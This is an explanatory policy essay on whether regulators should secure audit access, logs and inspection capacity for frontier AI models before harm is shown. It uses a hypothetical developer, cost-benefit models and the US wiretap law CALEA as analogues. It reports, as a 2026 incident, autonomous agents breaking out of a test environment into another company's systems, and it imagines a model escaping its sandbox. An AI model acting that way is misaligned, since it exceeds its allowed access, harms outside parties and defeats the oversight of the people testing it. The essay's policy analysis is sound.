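# Reserving audit access and oversight rights for AI systems before their risks are established

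## What it means to secure access before harm is shown

An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices that uses non-public information. The debate centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Their developers usually keep the workings private. In many other industries, independent scrutiny began only after a major disaster, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether AI should follow the same pattern, or whether a regulator should have the right and the means to inspect a system before anyone has shown that it causes harm.

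A hypothetical developer, Oxbow, has just finished training a new general-purpose model. Its engineers already use the model to write code, and the company plans to sell access to it in ten weeks. Oxbow's own tests found nothing alarming. The model has hurt no one, no one outside the company has had access to it, and no researcher has published a reason to fear this model in particular. An official at the regulator must now decide what to ask Oxbow for.

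### Four things she could ask for

The word "oversight" covers four requests that differ a good deal in price and in purpose.

An access right is a legal entitlement to see or test a system, its records or the people who built it. If a statute gives the regulator such a right over Oxbow, the immediate burden on the company is small. It needs some lawyers' time and has to accept that an outsider may one day read its files. Developers do have reason to mind that, because stronger forms of access bring an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). But most of that exposure comes from using the right rather than granting it. Once the right is in place, the regulator can examine the system later without first negotiating for access.

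An oversight hook is a technical or organisational feature that a developer builds in advance to make later inspection possible. Oxbow might keep logs of what its model did inside the company, save checkpoints (snapshots of the model partway through training), or build an interface through which an evaluator can run tests. Oxbow has to pay for storage and engineering from the first day, and it also has to protect the archive of checkpoints from theft. In return, the evidence still exists when the regulator wants it. If Oxbow deletes its logs after thirty days, an inspector who arrives on day forty can't read them, even with full legal authority.

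Reserved capacity is the staff, computing power, secure facilities and money that a regulator holds ready so that it can use an access right. Without it, the regulator has to start hiring when it already needs an answer. Oxbow pays for this capacity on the first day only if the law funds it through a levy on developers; otherwise taxpayers pay. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat an auditor's authority as a bundle of model access, data and computing power, so a right of access is only part of it. Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates, which they stress are uncertain: $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit lasting several weeks to a few months, $1 million or more for a deeper one, and several million dollars a year for continuous access.

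An intervention power is authority to delay, restrict or withdraw the model. It lets the regulator act on what the other three powers only help it learn, and it is the only one of the four that can make Oxbow lose the product. It burdens the company even when the regulator doesn't use it, because investors and customers have to allow for a possible delay to the release.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-discussed proposal, lists registration and reporting duties that give regulators visibility separately from the means of enforcing safety standards, which might go as far as licences. Two bills from July 2026 differ in a similar way. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), the Frontier Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, while the AI Kill Switch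 Act would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Engineers would have to build a kill switch in advance, as they would an audit hook, but it serves the power to stop a system. Someone can consistently think that the state shouldn't delay Oxbow's model on present evidence and still want the logs kept.

### When is a risk "established"?

Oxbow might answer each of these requests by telling the regulator to come back once it has established a risk. That could mean at least four things.

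The weakest basis for concern is a plausible mechanism, meaning that somebody can describe step by step how a model like Oxbow's might do damage. For example, a system that writes good code might also find flaws in other people's software and, with a network connection, exploit them. Nobody has checked whether this model can. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them.

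A measured dangerous capability is firmer evidence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators typically give a system a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. In Oxbow's case, they might watch the model produce a working attack on a test server. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. The same caution applies to Oxbow's clean results.

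The next stage is a near miss, which Wei and Heim (2025) define in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* as an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, Oxbow's model might get out of its test environment and reach an outside company's server before an engineer notices and cuts the connection. If nobody notices and the model corrupts that company's records, the harm is realised and there is no longer any question whether the risk exists.

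This ladder ranks risks by how much has been shown, not by how bad the outcome would be. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's guide to definitions, points out that risk depends on both probability and severity. A model that costs one customer a small refund has reached the top rung, while a credible route to a large cyberattack may stay at the bottom for years. Waiting for evidence is therefore much riskier for some dangers than for others.

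The level of harm an event reaches is also open to dispute. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes harm to property, which would plausibly cover a break-in at another firm. Yet Goyal and colleagues report that the event did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which requires reports only for a narrow class of incidents, mainly those involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

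SB 53 sets a trigger there, meaning a fact or finding that must exist before a right, duty or power takes effect. California put this trigger close to realised harm, but legislators could have put it elsewhere. Wei and Heim's framework allows a reporting system to collect near misses, or hazards that have not yet led to any event. The Frontier Act would base obligations on a system's capabilities, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). A rule can also have no trigger. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a discussion draft released by members of the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an audit twice a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

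One law can also set different triggers for different rights. It might require Oxbow to keep logs unconditionally, let the regulator test the model once there is a plausible mechanism for harm, and let it delay release only after a measured capability or a near miss. Some combinations work badly. If the regulator may test the model only after a test has found a dangerous capability, it depends on Oxbow to run that first test. If every right depends on an incident or a finding of risk, the regulator is relying on later acquisition, which means it gets access only after the need has arisen.

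### Inspection, approval and publication

A right to inspect differs from a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines, though the two are easily confused. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Oxbow could not sell its model under that regime until the regulator approved it. With only a right to inspect in place, the release goes ahead at the end of the ten weeks unless somebody uses a separate power to stop it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that governments can require tests, audits or disclosure without tying them to approval. For instance, a 2023 executive order in the United States required developers of certain models to report test results.

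They add that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments before the decision, rather than from the decision itself. Inspection can therefore be expensive even when it carries no veto. If the regulator's letter requires the same tests as a licence would, Oxbow bears most of the cost of getting a licence.

Inspection can begin with less knowledge than approval requires. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see that testing is under way, and largely knows which adverse events to look for, such as liver damage. They doubt that frontier AI fits this pattern well, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and partly because the harms are deeply uncertain. An inspector must also at least know that Oxbow exists and which model she is looking at, but she can inspect it before deciding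 what would count as failing.

Oxbow could also offer to publish a safety report and nothing more. Developers commonly release such reports, often called system cards, and they are useful because they contain claims that an auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication is not enough. Some details are legitimately confidential, and many need an expert to interpret them. Public material also rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Oxbow has already used its model internally for some time, and a report that covers only the product on sale would omit that use.

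### Who may look, and at what

Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into verification, which confirms a specific claim such as a figure for training compute, and evaluation, which measures or characterises the system and the organisation behind it. At least three kinds of outsider could do this work at Oxbow.

Government bodies get access by law, and how much they get depends on the body and the kind of system. The EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain the datasets behind a high-risk system and, in limited circumstances, its source code. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, notes that this normally doesn't let officials give the model new data and observe what it does. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models such as Oxbow's let the European Commission evaluate the model itself.

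A licensed private auditor works for a separate firm that the government certifies. The House draft would use such auditors, calling them "independent verification organizations" and having the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation approve them. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because they can pay more and grow faster than agencies, and because spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Brundage and colleagues still expect that the most demanding audits would need government involvement.

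An invited evaluator has access because the developer agrees to it. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The developer also sets the conditions. According to critics and published terms cited in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance and cannot read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic has promised access comparable to an employee's to its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer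 for an extended period. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy it already does business with, and will pay for the work itself.

What any of them can find out depends on the access Oxbow gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into the levels that most later writers use, and Brundage and colleagues add access to logs and people.

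| What Oxbow opens | Usual name | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to the auditor's inputs | Black-box access | Run standard tests and search by hand for inputs that produce harmful answers |
| Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Grey-box access | Guide that search with information that the answers alone do not reveal |
| The weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its internal activations, and permission to train it further | White-box access | Study the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and bring out dormant capabilities by retraining |
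| Source code, training data, design documents, results of internal tests | Outside-the-box access | Trace a fault to a dataset or a decision, and design better tests |
| System logs and records of computing use | Usually part of outside-the-box access | Reconstruct what the model did, and look for training runs that the company did not disclose |
| Staff, through interviews | No settled name | Find out how a written procedure works in practice |

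Developers can give auditors deep access to a model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters, which partly addresses developers' fear of theft. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that how much more depends on the question the auditor is asking.

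The official handling Oxbow's file still has two questions to answer. The first is whether early access is worth the money, since the logs and inspectors cost the same even if the model turns out to be harmless. The second is how much she can fairly demand of a company that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

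## The argument for early access and the objections to it

Supporters of early access tend to make their argument in pieces. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evidence about the risks of a frontier model lies largely with its developer.
2. Without access, outsiders cannot produce the evidence that would justify giving them access.
3. Access costs more, or yields less, when a regulator seeks it late.
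4. Inspecting a model restricts its developer very little.
5. So the regulator should secure access now.

If the premises about evidence are right, an official who waits for proof that Oxbow's model is dangerous will get it only if Oxbow chooses to provide it or an accident reveals it. She could accept that and still decide to wait, because access might be easy to obtain later, or inspection might burden the company more than supporters of inspection admit. The argument therefore also needs the premises about the difficulty of late access and the burden of inspection.

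### The dilemma of control

The reasoning for early access predates modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a "dilemma of control". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see those problems, too much else depended on the car to change it easily.

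Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international scientific review. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave it unprepared.

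Collingridge proposed a way out of his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct, in words Croy quotes, when "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and costs little to put right. He also wanted monitoring to continue for as long as anyone could still debate the technology.

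Early access helps inspectors discover mistakes. If Oxbow's release turns out to be a mistake, an inspector with logs will find out sooner, but the logs won't make the release any easier to undo once thousands of businesses depend on the model. Making it easier to undo requires a power to intervene or customers who can switch.

Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it in the early days of a technology. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution, because people had neither the foresight to want one nor the means to build it. Only a prediction that the mistakes will be serious can justify the expense, and Collingridge had ruled out prediction.

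Croy's own solution is to treat ignorance as a matter of degree. An official in 2026 knows more about frontier AI than anyone in 1908 knew about the future of cars, and can at least name cyberattacks and help with weapons as risks to look for. But she still needs some kind of forecast, so an argument for early access fails if it depends on her not needing one.

### Where the evidence is

Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier labs hold the most complete information about what their models can do and how they might fail. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers' average disclosure scores were 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models after release.

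The California report also draws on the oil industry. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The example shows only that a company can hold good evidence for years while the public debate goes on without it.

Some of the evidence may not exist even inside the company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes ordinary legal advice that warns firms about engineers who report suspected design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer may later use the emails to sway a jury. A developer that follows this advice will have little in its files for an inspector to find, so a right only to read Oxbow's documents could achieve little. Casper and his co-authors also want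 the law to require developers to create documents, including risk assessments, records of computing use and incident reports.

One objection to early access is that developers already test their models and publish much of what they find. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues cite these disclosures to show that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had rated its risk level as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Outsiders learned all of this in the first half of 2025 without any legal right of access.

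These disclosures are evidence that the companies don't hide everything, but the companies chose what to publish and when. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the publication Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported in 2025 that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results. During those weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested its model for safety at all.

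Relying on companies to disclose incidents voluntarily raises the same difficulty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that serious incidents may go unreported and cites two from May and June 2026 that came to light only later. Voluntary disclosure is least reliable for the results a company would rather keep to itself, which are the ones a regulator most needs.

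A better objection is that Oxbow doesn't have some of the evidence either. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, notes that a technology's effects often become visible only once people have deployed it widely and built it into their work. Inspecting Oxbow's servers before release won't reveal how the model will affect the market for junior programmers. Bommasani and colleagues accept the general point and say that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology's risks and harms. So the premise that developers hold the evidence is strong for a model's capabilities, its use inside the company and its failed tests, but much weaker for its effects on society, which a regulator would learn more about from surveys and user reports.

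### Whether evidence has to come first

Suppose Oxbow agrees to open its model once the official shows some grounds for concern. She would need access to the model to find those grounds. American chemicals law put regulators in much the same position for decades.

Politicians, investors and researchers have asked that evidence come before policy. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before it justifies "highly committal" policy.

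Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing information. They list fifteen process measures, including a register of frontier models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. A legislature could adopt any of them without first deciding which of the alleged risks is real.

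They also attack the motives behind calls for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies made similar calls when they wanted delay, and five of the seventeen researchers had commercial affiliations that their article didn't list. A note added to the article later says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, because asking for strong evidence before a large and lasting commitment is sensible regardless of who asks.

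The two camps are closer on access than this exchange suggests. Five of the seventeen, including Rishi Bommasani, went on to write or advise on the California report, which recommends steps to increase transparency even where nobody has fully established a causal link to harm. The report describes this as policy that generates evidence, which is nearly what Casper and his co-authors had asked for four months earlier.

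The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can price a car policy because it has records of many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules of the game are exact. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither records of similar events nor exact rules, and their personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI is poorly suited to regulation in advance, because its risks are hard to identify before deployment.

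They still support several measures as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be like. These include transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, and mandatory reports of adverse events. It is less clear whether they would also support compelled inspection of an unreleased model that nobody suspects of being dangerous, which is the part of the argument still in dispute.

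The idea that outsiders can produce no evidence without a new right is also partly wrong, since anyone can test a released model by sending it questions. But Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research. They also report that in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't ban or sue people who test models in good faith. A safe harbour could produce a lot of evidence about released models at almost no cost, but it wouldn't help with Oxbow's model, which nobody outside the company can query. The circle is therefore real for unreleased models and for anything in a developer's logs, but it is less of a problem for products already on sale.

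### Searching without a hypothesis

Suppose the official gets in. If nobody has told her what might be wrong, it is fair to ask what she is looking for.

A political version of this worry starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is requiring a licence to develop a model, which restricts freedom much more than an inspection does. But an inspection still compels a company to open its private property to officials because of a fear the company may not share. There are also legal limits on such searches.

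The other version is statistical, and supporters of audits tend to overlook it. If the official runs twenty independent tests on a safe model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An inspector who runs many tests will therefore usually find something, and Oxbow will have to explain it.

She can greatly reduce this problem by writing down her tests and thresholds before she begins, and by repeating any alarming result on new material. She can also start from Oxbow's own statements. If the company says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, or that no employee used it without logging, she can test that claim without suspecting wrongdoing. The objection keeps most of its force against open-ended searches, where the inspector has no claim to verify and no list of tests.

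### What waiting costs

It is often assumed without argument that access becomes harder to secure later. *Radical Optionality*, a paper whose premises also appear on the Institute for Law & AI's website, assumes that governments will need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI, and that society therefore can't wait until such systems arrive to start. That is plausible, but a government could say the same of any capacity it might one day want. Economists have a more precise way to assess whether acting early is worthwhile.

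Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*, independently studied irreversible decisions. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model in two periods. An owner must decide whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building now is permanent, but if she leaves the land wild, she can choose again in the second period, when she will know how much each use is worth.

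Take some invented values for the second period. Built land will be worth 40. Wild land will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who has to settle the matter today compares 40 with an average of 50 and keeps the land wild, so she expects 50. An owner who can wait and see does better. Half the time she keeps wild land worth 100 and half the time she builds and gets 40, which averages 70. The difference of 20 is the option value. With W for the worth of wild land, D for developed land and E for an average over everything that might happen, the general form is:

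option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

The value of being able to choose after learning the facts can never be negative, because the person choosing can still make the choice she would have made in ignorance. Oxbow would remove that option by deleting its logs, as the owner does by building, whereas keeping them lets the regulator decide later whether they matter.

People who invoke option value in policy debates sometimes forget two of the model's conditions. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. Logs therefore have no option value if nobody ever reads them, or if the official who reads them has no power to respond and no one to warn. Even an option with positive value may not justify the burden of securing it.

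A simple rule brings the cost in. The official should reserve access now if

c + s < p(C + L·h)

Here c is the cost of building access now, and s is the expected loss from leaks and misuse that result from having it. The variable p is the chance that she will need access, C is the cost of obtaining it later, L is the number of months she would then have to wait, and h is the loss per month of waiting.

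Suppose, in millions of dollars, that c = 20, s = 10, C = 120 and h = 15, with p = 0.2 and L = 9. Building now costs 20 + 10 = 30. Building later costs 120, plus 9 × 15 = 135 for nine months of delay, for a total of 255. There is a one-in-five chance of having to pay that total, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 255 = 51. Since 30 is less than 51, she should build now. The two costs are equal when p is 30/255, or about 0.12.

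The answer is sensitive to almost every number:

| What changes | Cost of building now | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 51 | Build now |
| Leaks and misuse cost 60 instead of 10 | 80 | 51 | Wait |
| The chance of need is 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 30 | 25.5 | Wait |
| The delay lasts 3 months instead of 9 | 30 | 33 | Build now, narrowly |
| A month of delay costs nothing | 30 | 24 | Wait |
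| Later access costs nothing to obtain | 30 | 27 | Wait |

Security deserves more attention than it usually gets in this debate. If a store of Oxbow's checkpoints attracts thieves, the expected loss can exceed all the savings from early access, and building would make sense only if the probability of need were above 0.31.

The last row covers a serious objection to the premise. A disaster creates political will, so a legislature that would have fought over an access bill for years may pass one in a week. Investigators would also know what to look for by then. In that case, late access would be easy to obtain and well targeted, and the remaining reasons to build early would be the harm done during the delay and the permanent loss of some evidence, such as deleted logs.

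Narayanan and Kapoor would object to p, and Croy's complaint about corrigibility leads to the same objection. If nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe, writing 0.2 looks like false precision. The problem is milder here because the official needs only to judge whether p is above or below 0.12, which is easier than naming a figure. Also, p is the chance that she will need to look, which is a much more ordinary event than a catastrophe. A break-in at another company, a leaked memo or a disputed safety claim would be reason enough. Such events happen often enough for people to count them, as the incidents of 2026 show.

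Croy's point about the air-quality monitors does require a change to the rule. Engineers who build an interface today may build the wrong one. If it is useless half the time, it saves only half of the 51, or 25.5, and the official should wait. With these numbers, the interface must be useful about six times in ten to justify building it now. General-purpose records, such as logs of what a model did, are more likely to meet that threshold than a tool built for one test.

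A decision-maker can apply the rule to each measure separately. A legal right that imposes little burden until someone uses it may pass easily, while an archive of model checkpoints that thieves could target may fail.

### What an audit is worth

So far, the loss from each month without access has been set arbitrarily at 15. The actual loss depends on what the official would have learned from an audit and whether it would have changed her mind.

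Suppose now that a model has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous. Restricting it removes the danger but causes a loss of 100, whether or not the model is dangerous. Leaving a dangerous model unrestricted causes a loss of 1,000. If the official knows nothing more, she should restrict the model, because she would lose 100 by restricting it and an average of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 by not restricting it.

A perfect audit would let her restrict only the dangerous models. Her average cost would fall to 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the audit would be worth 100 − 20 = 80, the most that any audit of this model could be worth.

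Suppose a realistic audit catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous and 80 are safe, the audit flags 14 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Restricting those 22 costs 2,200, and the 6 dangerous models it misses cost 6,000. The total is 8,200, or 82 per model.

| What the official does | Cost of restrictions per model | Cost of dangerous models left alone | Total |
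|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts every model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Restricts none | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Follows a perfect audit | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows the realistic audit | 22 | 60 | 82 |

The realistic audit is worth 100 − 82 = 18, less than a quarter of the value of a perfect one. Almost all of the loss comes from the six dangerous models that passed the audit, and only 8 comes from false alarms.

A weaker audit can be worthless or even harmful. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 60%, the audit misses two more dangerous models and the average cost rises back to 100, so the audit is worth nothing. At 50%, it does harm if the official believes it, because following its results would cost her 118 per model, when she could restrict them all for 100 each. A sensible official would disregard a clean result from such an audit, so there would be no point in commissioning it. Above 60%, every ten percentage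 points added to the catch rate raise the audit's value by 18 per model.

The result depends on what she would have done without the audit. Most governments don't restrict a model on a one-in-five suspicion, and many have no power to. If she would otherwise leave every model alone, for a loss of 200, the 70% audit reduces the loss by 118 and even the 50% audit reduces it by 82. This may explain some of the disagreement about whether audits are worth having. People who expect a government to do nothing without an audit will value even a mediocre one highly, while those who expect it to be cautious will worry that a clean report gives false comfort. In both cases, an audit helps only if someone acts on a bad result.

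The two calculations are also related. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) showed that in a yes-or-no decision like this one, option value can never exceed the value of the information. If audits are too weak to change any decision, going a month without them loses nothing. The right-hand side of the rule then falls to 24 at most, and reserving access for 30 is a waste. To justify the expense of early access, the official therefore has to show that her inspectors could catch most of the dangerous models.

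### Whether inspection stays small

The remaining premise is that inspecting AI systems places few restrictions on developers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that paperwork and protocols burden developers, but consider this burden far lighter than that of substantive rules. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, which makes it easier to share.

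That argument is convincing for documents and records, but less so for compulsory tests before release, which can cost Oxbow nearly as much as a licence would. An inspection can also delay a launch, even when the inspector has no veto, if customers decide to wait for her report. The premise is true of an unused right and of most record-keeping, but less true of deeper inspections.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor favour building society's resilience over emergency powers. Downes, an education writer who disagrees with much of the essay, quotes its three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal processes of governance.

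An ordinary statute that lets officials look at Oxbow's model meets this test fairly well. It responds to an anticipated harm, but it leaves the company free to release the model, and it has to pass through the legislature. It does worse on responsibility, because even if the fear is that criminals will misuse the model, the duty to allow access falls on Oxbow, which has committed no crime.

Many opponents worry that even if a right to inspect is modest when it passes, a later government could widen it, attach a veto to it, or use what the inspectors collect for some other purpose. People had the same fear about wiretap rules long before they had it about AI.

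Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulatory creep happens, but reply that a process rule doesn't force anyone to adopt a substantive one. If stricter rules follow, they argue, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive. They think it would be risky to protect a democratic society from information about what it consumes.

That reply works when legislators tighten the rules because an audit found something alarming, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. But an access regime can also grow when audits find nothing. Once it exists, it has staff, a budget and perhaps a levy on developers, and private auditors earn fees from it. Large developers may come to favor rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. All of these groups can want the regime to continue even without evidence of danger.

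Collingridge's dilemma applies to access laws as much as to the technology, because nobody can foresee all of a law's faults while it is still easy to change. The OECD says of cost-benefit analysis in general that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the harm it is meant to prevent. If an access law is hard to repeal, postponing it also has an option value, which has to be weighed against the option value of early access. Supporters of early access who count only the latter are applying the argument inconsistently.

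The asymmetry still seems to favour keeping records, because a legislature can repeal a law, though with difficulty, while nobody can restore a deleted log. It less clearly favours a permanent inspectorate. Collingridge's advice suggests reducing the risk by making the access law itself easy to correct. The legislature could name the purposes for which officials may use what they see, and let the right expire after a few years unless it votes to renew it. But the right might lapse in a quiet year, shortly before an incident in which the official would have needed it, and she would again be seeking access late.

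## Industries where access was secured in advance

Governments have passed laws securing access to other technologies in advance, and some of those laws are now old enough to evaluate. Since the 1990s, American phone companies have had to build wiretapping capability into their networks, whether or not the police want to tap anyone. Countries that renounce nuclear weapons must show inspectors the plans of a nuclear plant before it starts operating, even if no one suspects them of cheating.

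### Phone networks that police can tap

Police once tapped a phone by finding the copper wire that ran to the caller's home. In the early 1990s the FBI told Congress that mobile phones, call forwarding and speed dialling were making taps harder. Congress responded with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in 1994, which required phone companies to make sure that a tap would work once the police had permission for it. CALEA gave the police no new authority to listen. That authority comes from older statutes, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006).

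Section 103 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires a telecommunications carrier to be able to intercept one subscriber's calls without picking up anyone else's. The carrier must also supply records of who called whom, send the calls and records to a police site away from its own premises, and protect the privacy of its other customers. Police agencies may not demand a particular design or block a new service, and a carrier doesn't have to decrypt messages unless it provided the encryption and holds the key.

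Section 104 adds a separate duty to hold capacity, because a network that can handle one tap might not handle fifty. The government had to publish two numbers for each area. "Actual" capacity is the number of simultaneous interceptions a company must be ready to carry immediately, and "maximum" capacity is the number it must be able to expand to quickly. The FBI's final notice, *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1998), described the maximum as allowing for worst-case scenarios and stressed that neither number was a forecast of the taps it planned. The notice was the FBI's third attempt, after a first in October 1995. Companies had until March 2001 to comply.

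The reserved capacity was enough for about 189,000 simultaneous interceptions across all areas. That figure comes from dividing the FBI's estimated total cost, $86.8 million, by its estimate of $460 per interception, which relied on the only figure any company had supplied. The capacity was so large partly because the FBI counted any two past interceptions on the same day as simultaneous. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit told the FBI to justify that choice, and the FBI was still answering in 2006. An agency that estimates its own future need for access has an obvious reason to guess high.

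CALEA required every phone company to build the capability for wiretaps by a fixed date, whether or not the company or its customers were suspected of anything. Each use of a tap requires a court order or other lawful authorisation, and under section 105 an employee of the company has to activate it, so the police can't switch one on by themselves.

### Who paid for the taps

Congress divided the bill according to the age of the equipment.

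| What needs changing | Who pays | What happens if the government doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed by 1 January 1995 | The government, for all reasonable costs | The equipment counts as compliant until the company replaces it or makes a major upgrade |
| Newer equipment, where compliance is "reasonably achievable" | The company | The company must comply anyway |
| Newer equipment, where compliance is not reasonably achievable | The government may pay the extra reasonable cost | The company counts as compliant |
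| Capacity that a company has reported it lacks | The government may pay | The company counts as compliant |

The Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, decides what is reasonably achievable. It asks whether compliance would cause "significant difficulty or expense" for the company or its users, and it must weigh ten named factors, including public safety, privacy, household phone bills, the company's finances and the effect on competition. The test lets a regulator compare the burden of access with the need for it without proving that any particular phone line is dangerous.

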